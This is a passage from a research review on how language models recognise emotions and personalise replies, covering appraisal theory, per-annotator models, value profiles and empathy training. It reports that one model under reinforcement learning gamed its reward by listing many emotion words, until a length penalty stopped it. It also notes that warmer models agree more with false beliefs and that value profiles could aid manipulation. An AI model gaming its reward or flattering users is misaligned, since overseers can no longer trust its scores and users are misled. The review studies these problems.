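Ogg and colleagues' result also gives only limited support to single labels, because their raters scored every word on all five emotions, from "not at all" to "extremely", rather than choosing one category. The models closely matched these sets of intensities. The result favours describing feelings with emotion words over describing them with two general scales, but it doesn't show whether one word is enough. The match was also between average ratings, but when the researchers compared the spread, repeated runs of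 a model always varied less than people did.

*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) also suggests that emotion words suit language models better than bare numbers do. It compared two ways of predicting valence and arousal from people's writing. Asking a language model for the numbers directly worked no better than asking it for emotion words and converting these to numbers, so a developer who needs these scores may not have to train a model to write them. On the test set, the team's system reached correlations of 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal.

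### Free emotion words

A fixed list of emotions forces annotators to choose "anger" for someone who would have written "livid" or "fed up". *Fluent but Unfeeling* tested 14 language models without such a list, by hiding the word a Reddit user had chosen for their own emotion and having the models fill it in. Its dataset, EXPRESS, contains about 33,700 posts and 251 emotion terms.

GPT-4o gave the exact word 31.3% of the time, and 36.4% when the prompt included four similar posts with their answers. RoBERTa, a far smaller model pretrained to fill in missing words, reached 31.8%. Most models did worse when asked to reason step by step. Many wrong answers were milder than the correct word, such as "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". Models also tended to answer "anxious" and "frustrated" where people had written "restless", "irritated" or "disheartened".

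Exact matching is a strict test when many words are nearly synonymous, so the researchers also compared the basic emotions and the positive or negative tone associated with each word. By this measure, GPT-4o was fully right for 38.8% of the hidden words. But "angry" and "furious" have the same associations, so a model loses no points on this measure for predicting "angry" every time the hidden word is "furious".

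Three specialists in emotion compared GPT-4o's word with the writer's for 213 posts where the two clearly differed, and chose between them without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. *Fluent but Unfeeling* reports that the specialists often found the model's word more specific and the writer's a better fit with the rest of the post. Their agreement was low (0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Whether the model's word was a mistake in those 97 posts depends on whether the goal is to give a plausible reading of the post or to identify the writer's own feeling.

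EXPRESS only tests models, but someone could train on it by making the hidden word the one correct answer. That word would be another hard label, chosen from 251 categories instead of 28. A model that answered "irritated" when the writer used "annoyed" would get no credit for coming close.

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a training method that does give such credit. Their model takes in video, sound and text and can answer with any number of emotion words. Ordinary training compares tokens, and the team gives the example of "joyful" and "awful", which are similar under the loss but opposite in meaning. They therefore scored answers by meaning, using emotion wheels, which are charts that group related emotion words. Gradient-based training can't optimise that score directly, so they used it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

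The model soon found a way to earn reward without understanding more. Since synonyms cost nothing and every extra word might match, it wrote long lists of emotions. The team responded with a penalty for length. In one version, if the annotators gave $n$ words and the model gives $m$, which is more than $n$, the reward becomes

$$r' = \frac{n}{m}\,r$$

A model that lists six emotions when the annotators listed three still receives half its reward. All three penalties the team tried stopped the long lists and lowered the final score by less than one point.

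On a test with free emotion words, the new model scored 68.1 out of 100, compared with 62.5 for the earlier version. Training the earlier version on the same data with the ordinary loss raised its score only to 62.8, so nearly all the gain came from the reward, not the extra examples. The table gives average scores for the other tasks with video, sound and text combined.

| | Earlier model | After reinforcement learning |
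|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions, four tests | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| Positive or negative sentiment, four tests | 84.2 | 83.0 |

The loss on sentiment was small but appeared on all four tests. Lian and colleagues explain that the model produced detailed emotion words even when "positive" or "negative" would have been enough, which lowered its scores. As with Aya's intensity ratings, learning a richer format for one task didn't improve performance on a simpler one.

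### Appraisal theory and what it could add

The formats discussed so far describe a feeling but not why the person has it. According to appraisal theory, emotions arise from how people evaluate what happens to them. Sun and colleagues organise these evaluations around five questions: whether the event matters to the person (relevance), how sure they are about what is happening (certainty), whether the event helps or harms what they want (congruence), whether they or anyone else can change it (control), and who is responsible for it (accountability).

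Different answers lead to different feelings about the same event. Someone who chose the new job freely may feel guilty about leaving their father. If the employer insisted on the move at the last minute, the same person may be angry. If nothing they did would help their father, sadness may outweigh both. People also give different answers, partly because they value family and career differently. A model that learned appraisals could in principle infer an unusual emotion from an unusual evaluation, whereas a model trained on labels would tend to give the emotion that most people report. EmoLLM infers the user's evaluation before the emotion.

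To build CAREBench, the team asked 1,000 people to describe a recent emotional event, explain in their own words how they had evaluated it, rate it on 22 more specific appraisal questions, and then choose their emotions and rate their intensity. Outside readers then answered the same questions about each person from the story alone. Of the 1,000 people, 456 reported positive emotions and 771 reported negative ones, so at least 227 reported both, and a single label could not have fully described their experiences.

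The researchers tested six language models without further training. In the table, F1 measures how closely the emotions that a model or reader chose match the ones the person reported. The last column gives the error in predicting the person's appraisal ratings.

| | Negative emotions, F1 | Positive emotions, F1 | Error on appraisals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | .564 | .615 | .389 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .639 | .490 | .357 |
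| GPT-5.2 | .630 | .556 | .365 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | .617 | .513 | .430 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .601 | .450 | .395 |
| PsyLLM | .593 | .441 | .349 |
| EmoLLaMA | .532 | .224 | .443 |

Five of the six models named negative emotions more accurately than human readers did, although all six did worse on positive ones. However, models that did well at naming emotions, the last step, did not necessarily do well at the steps before it. PsyLLM, which its developers trained on artificial counselling conversations, predicted the appraisal ratings best but ranked fifth at naming emotions. Qwen made larger errors on the appraisals than people did but named negative emotions more accurately.

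Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the appraisals. They picked cases in which the person and a reader had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the scale, then gave the model the reader's explanation in place of the person's. A model that uses appraisals should shift its ratings in the direction that the reader's differed from the person's. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen generally did so. Llama and PsyLLM responded more weakly, even though they named negative emotions better than human readers did. EmoLLaMA, an older model trained on several emotion tasks and distinct from EmoLLM, hardly responded at all. Some models therefore seem to link situations to emotion words without relying much on how the person saw them.

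The models also had trouble producing useful appraisals. All six predicted the appraisal ratings better when they were given the person's own explanation. But they got worse at naming negative emotions when they had to write the explanation themselves before using it, with F1 falling by .055 for Claude and .103 for GPT-5.2. The researchers noticed that models tended to exaggerate the emotion in their explanations, which may have made the next step less accurate.

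Human readers don't necessarily explain other people's appraisals well. In a check of 100 stories, judges rated 57% of Claude's explanations as consistent, compared with 45% of the readers', though they picked the human and Claude explanations as the best about equally often. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a good score for naming emotions doesn't show whether a model inferred them from the person's appraisals.

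Appraisals didn't solve the problem of disagreement either. Sun and colleagues ran the four open models repeatedly and checked whether their ratings varied on the same questions that divided the five human readers. The correlation was 0.20 for Qwen and below 0.10 for the other three. Giving the models descriptions of the readers' personalities and backgrounds helped little. Five readers are too few to measure disagreement precisely, which would lower the correlations somewhat even for a good model.

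### Sharper categories in models than in people

Human ratings cost £1.68 or more each, which is a strong incentive to have a language model write the appraisals instead. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) gives a reason for caution. The study presented eight models and 72 people in the United States with 270 everyday situations covering 15 emotions. Each question named the emotion, for instance by asking the participant to imagine feeling guilty about an event. The participants rated the event on 17 appraisal scales, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it required.

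People's appraisal ratings varied widely within each emotion and overlapped between emotions. The models' ratings varied less within each emotion and differed more between emotions. A simple classifier given only the appraisal ratings identified the emotion with a macro F1 of 0.26 for people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models' ratings. Ratings from different models were also more similar to one another than ratings from different groups of people were.

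Some of the human variation is noise. Each situation had fewer than four raters on average, and they agreed only moderately. But individual differences were consistent between the two halves of each person's answers, and the main results held after the researchers controlled for sampling noise. The models were still more categorical than people when the researchers removed the emotion word from the prompt or asked the model to answer as someone of a particular nationality. Assigning the models some personalities made their ratings more varied, but less like those of people in general.

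The researchers examined saved versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from several stages of its training. After pretraining, its ratings for a single emotion were already too uniform, and its separation between emotions was below the human level. The separation grew most during mid-training, a later stage that uses data with a lot of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning and the other post-training methods barely changed the uniformity or the separation, but they made the model more certain of each answer.

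This was general training, so it can't show what training on emotion labels would do. But a developer who fine-tunes on single labels may start with a model that already separates emotions more sharply than people do. *Too Categorical to be Human* suggests that such consistency can help with repetitive annotation. If the developer uses the model to produce cheap appraisal ratings for training another model, though, the new model will learn from data where guilt, for example, looks much the same for everyone, and which mostly lacks the individual differences that made appraisals worth collecting.

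## Training for individual people's feelings and values

A model can predict exactly how common each emotion is among people who send a message and still misread an individual sender. Suppose 100 people write, "They've offered me the promotion, but I'd have to move six hours away from my parents," and 60 of them mainly feel joy while 40 mainly feel sadness. A model that matches this split gives joy a probability of 0.6 for every sender. If it has to pick one emotion, it picks joy and is wrong about the 40 who mainly feel sadness.

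Suppose half of these people care more about achievement than about living near their family, and the other half care more about family. In the first half, 45 feel joy and 5 feel sadness. In the second half, 15 feel joy and 35 feel sadness. A model with information about the sender's priorities could answer "joy" for the first group and "sadness" for the second, and would be right 80 times instead of 60. Better votes from the crowd can't produce this improvement, because the missing information is about the sender.

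Adding readers doesn't reliably help either. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) compared the emotions readers guessed from social media posts with the emotions the posts' authors reported. A majority vote identified the author's emotion little better than a single reader did, although voting helped more in enISEAR.

People also report different feelings about the same event. In *Persona-E²*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people how they would feel on reading each of 3,111 events from news, social media and everyday life. They scored each person on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and put people with similar scores into six groups. Agreement within the groups was only 49% to 61%, though this was 8 to 26 percentage points higher than agreement with people outside the group.

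Personality may explain less of this than the gaps suggest. The gap shrank as the groups got larger, from 26 points for the group of three people to 20 for the group of four, 18 for five and 8 for eleven. Small groups tend to show more agreement by chance, since the most common answer among three people always has at least a third of the votes. Yang and colleagues report equalising the sample sizes, but the pattern suggests that some of this effect remained.

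### Predicting each annotator separately

If a dataset records who chose each label, a model can learn to predict each annotator's answer. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave one BERT model a separate classification head for every annotator. All the heads use the same hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ for text $i$, but each has its own weights $W_j$, so annotator $j$'s predicted probabilities are

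$$q^{(j)}_i = \text{softmax}(W_j\,\mathbf{h}_i)$$

Each annotator labels only some of the texts, so the loss adds up the labels that exist. If $A_i$ is the set of people who labelled text $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ chose, then

$$L = -\sum_i \sum_{j\in A_i} \ln q^{(j)}_i(y_{ij})$$

Every target here is still a hard label. But each annotator's labels train a separate head, so two people who disagree no longer pull the same scores in opposite directions. The shared part of the model still learns from everyone's labels.

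Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators labelled for hate speech. The table compares it with training on majority labels and with two other ways of predicting annotators' labels. The second column gives F1 for predicting the majority label, and the third gives F1 for predicting individual labels.

| Model | Majority label | Individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
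|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| One shared layer with an output per annotator | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Shared model with a head per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

Predicting each annotator's labels and then taking a vote worked slightly better than voting first and training on the result. Separate models for each annotator did worst at this, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train one. Because a figure is missing from the first row, the table can't show how much the heads improved predictions about individuals.

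The results for emotion were weaker. On GoEmotions, Davani and colleagues trained a yes-or-no classifier for each of Ekman's six emotions. With all 82 annotators, the separate heads predicted the majority label better than ordinary training only for joy and sadness. With the 53 annotators who had each given more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better for four emotions, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. Annotators marked fear in about 1.6% of cases, so someone who gave 1,000 labels would have provided only about 16 examples of it.

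The heads were more useful for predicting disagreement. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the spread of their answers matched the annotators' disagreement more closely than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty. But Davani and colleagues didn't report how accurately the heads predicted individual annotators' emotion labels. Those labels also record what an annotator thought a stranger was expressing, so a head trained on them could predict how a particular person would interpret the message about the promotion, but not how that person would feel about moving.

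### Jury learning

A developer who can predict individual annotators' judgements can also choose whose judgements to use. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a developer chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries with that make-up from the people who labelled the data. It then predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of the 100 averages.

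The model predicts a juror's rating from information about the text, the juror's demographic groups and the individual juror. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Most had rated only about 20 comments, so the model also uses ratings from people with similar rating patterns, much as a film recommendation system does.

| Information about the annotator | Average error in predicting a person's rating |
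|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Demographic groups | 0.81 |
| Demographic groups and individual identity | 0.61 |

Giving the model each annotator's identity reduced its error more than twice as much as giving it their demographic groups. It also made the errors more even across racial groups. The model without information about annotators had an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the full model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

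Sixteen online moderators then designed juries for a fictional platform. On average, their choices changed 13.6% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changed decisions tended to involve comments that annotators disagreed about.

Jury learning makes the choice of population explicit, but a jury's average is still a population target. For the message about the promotion, a developer could choose a jury of twelve people who had moved away from their parents for work, if the dataset recorded that. Their average might be closer to the sender's feelings than the average of all readers, but it would still be the same for every sender. A chatbot needs a jury made up only of the person using it, who is usually not in the training data.

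### Why demographic groups are poor stand-ins

When a model has no past answers from a user, developers may use age, gender or education instead. This can lead to the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if older people were on average sadder about moving away, many would still be delighted with the promotion.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics improve a model that already has a head for each annotator. They added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and trained the model on toxicity ratings from 5,002 people. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. The demographic layers did not significantly improve on the original model or on the random groups. For women's ratings, for instance,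 macro F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with gender layers and 62.4 with random ones.

This is compatible with Gordon and colleagues' finding that demographics reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81. They compared using demographics with having no information about the annotator, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues added demographics to a model that had already learned from each person's own ratings. Group averages can help a little when nothing else is available, but they are largely redundant once the model has individual ratings. The 2023 experiment used only American annotators and considered one attribute at a time, so it could have missed the effects of combinations, such as age and education.

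A later experiment in *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason for caution. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Along with the text, some versions received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, some received an arbitrary ID number for the annotator, and some received both.

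For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, adding demographics improved predictions a little, and adding the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding both was no better than adding the number alone. For new annotators, neither noticeably improved predictions over using the text alone. Demographics had mainly helped with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique, so the model was using the combination as another identification number. It had learned how particular annotators answered, but very little about how age or education relates to their answers.

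### Value profiles

A questionnaire about values can describe a new user without relying on demographic groups. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's framework of 19 basic values. The values form a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. They fall into four broad groups: openness to change, conservation (which includes security and tradition), self-enhancement (which includes achievement and power) and self-transcendence (which includes care and tolerance). No value counts as good or bad, and people differ in how much weight they give each.

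The questionnaire describes 57 people, and respondents rate how similar each one is to them on a scale from 1 to 6. A respondent's value profile consists of their average answer for each value, adjusted for their overall average. A positive score means the value matters more to them than their values do on average, and a negative score means it matters less.

Only some values bear on a given message, so a language model first rates the relevance of each as 0, 0.5 or 1. If $u_v$ is the user's score for value $v$ and $r_v$ is its relevance, then the value's priority is

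$$s_v = u_v\, r_v$$

The system selects the two highest-priority values. Here is how it might treat the promotion message from each of two users with invented profiles.

| Value | Relevance | First user's score | Priority | Second user's score | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1 | 1.2 | **1.2** | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Caring for people close to you | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | **1.1** |
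| Independence | 0.5 | 1.0 | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Security | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | **0.4** |

The reply should emphasise achievement and independence for the first user, and caring and security for the second. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores, such as achievement for the second user, for the model to give less weight.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this prompt alone and combined with two ways of changing the model itself. Activation steering used a direction for each value, and LoRA added a small set of weights for each value. They trained these weights on pairs of replies to make the reply expressing the value more likely than the one that didn't.

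The test used 152 profiles, chosen for their variety from a survey of 959 Americans, and scenarios in which two values conflict. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values. The table gives the correlation between the order of these ratings and the order of the user's values, followed by GPT-4o's 1-to-5 rating of the reply's logic. All the results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

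| Information and method | Match with the user's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | .131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | .133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with the whole profile | .292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | .372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | .478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and LoRA | .522 | 3.41 |

Demographics made almost no difference, which fits the results on annotators. Selecting a few relevant values worked better than supplying all 19, although part of this gain came from telling the model which values to give less weight. Also training the model produced the closest match. Logic ratings fell as the match improved. Human ratings fell from 4.10 for the replies without personal information to 3.88 for the LoRA replies, a smaller drop than in GPT-4o's ratings.

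Every method performed worst for users who put self-enhancement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that achievement, status and power conflict with the cautious, helpful character that models usually acquire in training. The first user in the example would therefore probably get a less well-matched reply than the second.

The improvements may also be hard for people to notice. In a separate check, 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Prompting with selected values raised their average rating for those values from 4.44 to only 4.62. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.48, so the larger differences in the table depend on a fairly rough measure.

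### Keeping to a person's values through a conversation

These tests covered single replies, but people usually discuss a decision like a promotion over several messages. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studied ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and another model playing the user. Each conversation set two of Schwartz's values against each other, either self-direction against security or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. The researchers could push the assistant and the simulated user towards the same value or towards opposite ones.

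They tracked the assistant's values with a probe on its activations. Without any steering, all three assistant models leaned towards self-direction over security and, less strongly, towards universalism over power. When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the value the assistant already favoured was ahead on average in 39 of 48 cases. Whether the push towards that value came from the instructions or the user made little difference.

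Instructions also lost their effect as conversations went on. In one set of conversations, the system prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to favour power, and the simulated user favoured it too. The model moved towards power for three or four turns, but by the seventh it favoured universalism again, a reversal that a test of only the first few replies would have missed.

Activation steering held its direction better but could make the text incoherent. When the researchers steered the same model towards security, it began repeating itself, and its coherence score fell from about 93 to 28 out of 100. Adjusting the steering during the conversation reduced this problem but did not prevent it.

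Both studies found that models are biased against power as a value, but their results on security differ. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found it easier to match users who prioritised conservation, which includes security, than users who prioritised openness to change, which includes self-direction. Liscio and colleagues found that models favoured self-direction. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. One study rated the text of replies and the other probed activations. The probe was only moderately accurate and wasn't checked against people's judgements of these conversations. Developers should therefore test a model for bias on the values that matter to their users.

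### Personalised empathy

In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt the style of support to each person. One person facing the move may want to talk through their guilt, while another may want a plan for visiting every month. The researchers started with 90,000 long-term interactions between people and chatbots. A language model inferred users' personalities from records of what they had said, then wrote new requests for support in their style.

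They then trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. For each user, a judge model wrote its own criteria for a good reply and used them to score how well the reply understood the person ($r_1$), how suitably it expressed empathy ($r_2$) and how the person would probably receive it ($r_3$). The main part of the reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores:

$$r = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_1}+\frac{1}{r_2}+\frac{1}{r_3}}$$

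The harmonic mean penalises a reply with one serious weakness. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. A warm, perceptive reply therefore scores much lower if the person it is written for would dislike it.

The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for users whose personality type was absent from training. Qwen also served as the judge during training, but DeepSeek did not.

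| Version | Qwen judge | DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.64 | 2.82 |
| Trained for empathy in general | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| Trained for personalised empathy | 4.44 | 3.38 |

General empathy training accounted for half the total improvement by the first judge's ratings and about 70% by the second's. Personalisation improved the replies further, though only modestly according to the second judge. Giving the original model a summary of the user's history made its replies slightly worse.

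Zheng and colleagues also changed the personal history that their trained model received. With the right history, in a version of the test with a single round of scoring during training, the average rating was 4.34. With no history it was 4.20, and with another user's history it was 3.47. The correct history therefore added 0.14 points, while the wrong one cost 0.73. If a history fits the user with probability $p$ and is otherwise as unsuitable as a stranger's, using it is worthwhile only when

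$$4.34\,p + 3.47\,(1-p) > 4.20, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.84$$

Most errors in a real profile would be less extreme than replacing the whole profile with a stranger's. But the calculation shows that a developer can't assume some personal information is always better than none.

### The assumed link between values and feelings

These studies all concern differences between people, but few of them measured anyone's emotion.

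| Work | What the researchers measured | Emotion? |
|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues | Annotators' judgements of hate speech and of emotion in other people's comments | Perceived, in part of the study |
| Yang and colleagues | How readers said they would feel about an event | Felt |
| Gordon and colleagues | Ratings of toxicity | No |
| Orlikowski and colleagues | Ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment | Only as positive or negative sentiment |
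| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Values expressed in replies | No |
| Liscio and colleagues | Values represented in activations | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Language models' ratings of empathy in replies | No |

Appraisal theory gives good reason to expect values to affect feelings, because values influence what people want and therefore how they evaluate an event. But someone who values achievement may still dread a promotion because they expect to fail, and two people with identical profiles may feel differently because only one has an ill parent.

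None of the three studies of values and personalised empathy tested whether a profile helps predict what a person feels. Researchers could test this by asking people to complete the values questionnaire and then report their emotions about the same set of events. They could compare a model's predictions from the event alone, with the person's own profile added, and with someone else's profile added. If the person's own profile didn't improve the predictions, a chatbot could still use it to give advice, but would have little reason to use it to infer emotions.

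### Objections to personalisation

Most people will never label hundreds of texts for a chatbot, and an annotator-level model can't be trained for someone who has labelled none. One approach is to use data from similar people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains a model on each group's labels. In its experiments on subjective language tasks, this worked better than training on majority labels or training a separate model for each annotator. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) applies a related idea to emotion in speech. It trains models of individual annotators on MSP-Podcast, then uses the models of similar annotators to predict a new annotator's answers.

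Both methods need at least a few answers from a new person to find out whom that person resembles. A questionnaire needs no labelled texts, but 57 questions are a lot to ask before a first conversation, and the answers are about values rather than emotions. To learn about emotions, a chatbot may do better to ask how the person feels about the promotion, since one direct answer can be more informative than many inferences.

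*Privacy.* A profile that helps a model predict someone's reactions is sensitive, and removing the person's name may not be enough to protect them. In the experiments on demographics, attributes helped most when their combination was unique to one annotator, which is also when they are most likely to identify that person. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers could recover such information or link it with other records. They recommend telling annotators about this risk and exploring differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much a model reveals about any one person.

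Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that people should give informed consent before a system uses their value profile and should be able to withdraw it. Both are easier to arrange for a questionnaire than for a personality that a model infers from old conversations, because the user may not know about the inference. Consent can also limit research. The 959 survey participants took part under terms that prevent the researchers from publishing the raw profiles, so other teams can't repeat the test on the same people.

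*Flattery.* A chatbot that always appeals to a person's priorities could tell the ambitious user to take the job and the family-minded user to stay, without helping either of them think it through. Training models to be warmer has already made them more likely to agree with false beliefs. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, so a company could use the same profile to manipulate that person. They see no technical solution, because a model that can personalise its advice can also persuade, and propose telling users when a reply is tailored to their values.

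A model can also use a profile without always agreeing with the user. Liscio and colleagues note that an assistant may reflect a user's values or offer a contrasting view, and that hearing opposing reasons can reduce hostility towards people who disagree. A chatbot could tell the person offered the promotion that leaving their parents would be painful, and still point out what they might gain by going. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's measure of success would partly penalise this reply, because it rewards expressing values in the user's own order. Their separate logic score depends partly on whether a reply addresses the main trade-offs, but a persuasive, one-sided reply could still do well on the first measure.

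Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose values because psychologists regard them as stable across situations, whereas Liscio and colleagues treat them as partly dependent on context. Choosing relevant values for each message allows some flexibility, so achievement can matter for a message about a promotion but not for one about a funeral. But the user's score for achievement stays the same until they retake the questionnaire, even if a parent's illness has changed their priorities. The relevance ratings are also the same for everyone, although people may disagree about which values a situation involves.

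Emotions change much faster than values, so a profile should give way easily to what the person says now. Suppose that the ambitious user's profile makes joy four times as likely as sadness. The user then writes, "I've been crying since they told me," which is 20 times as likely from someone who is sad as from someone who is happy. The odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{joy})}{P(\text{sadness})} = \frac{4}{1}\times\frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{5}$$

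If these are the only two possibilities, the model should now give sadness a probability of about 83%. A system that used the profile only to choose which values to emphasise would still praise the user's ambition.
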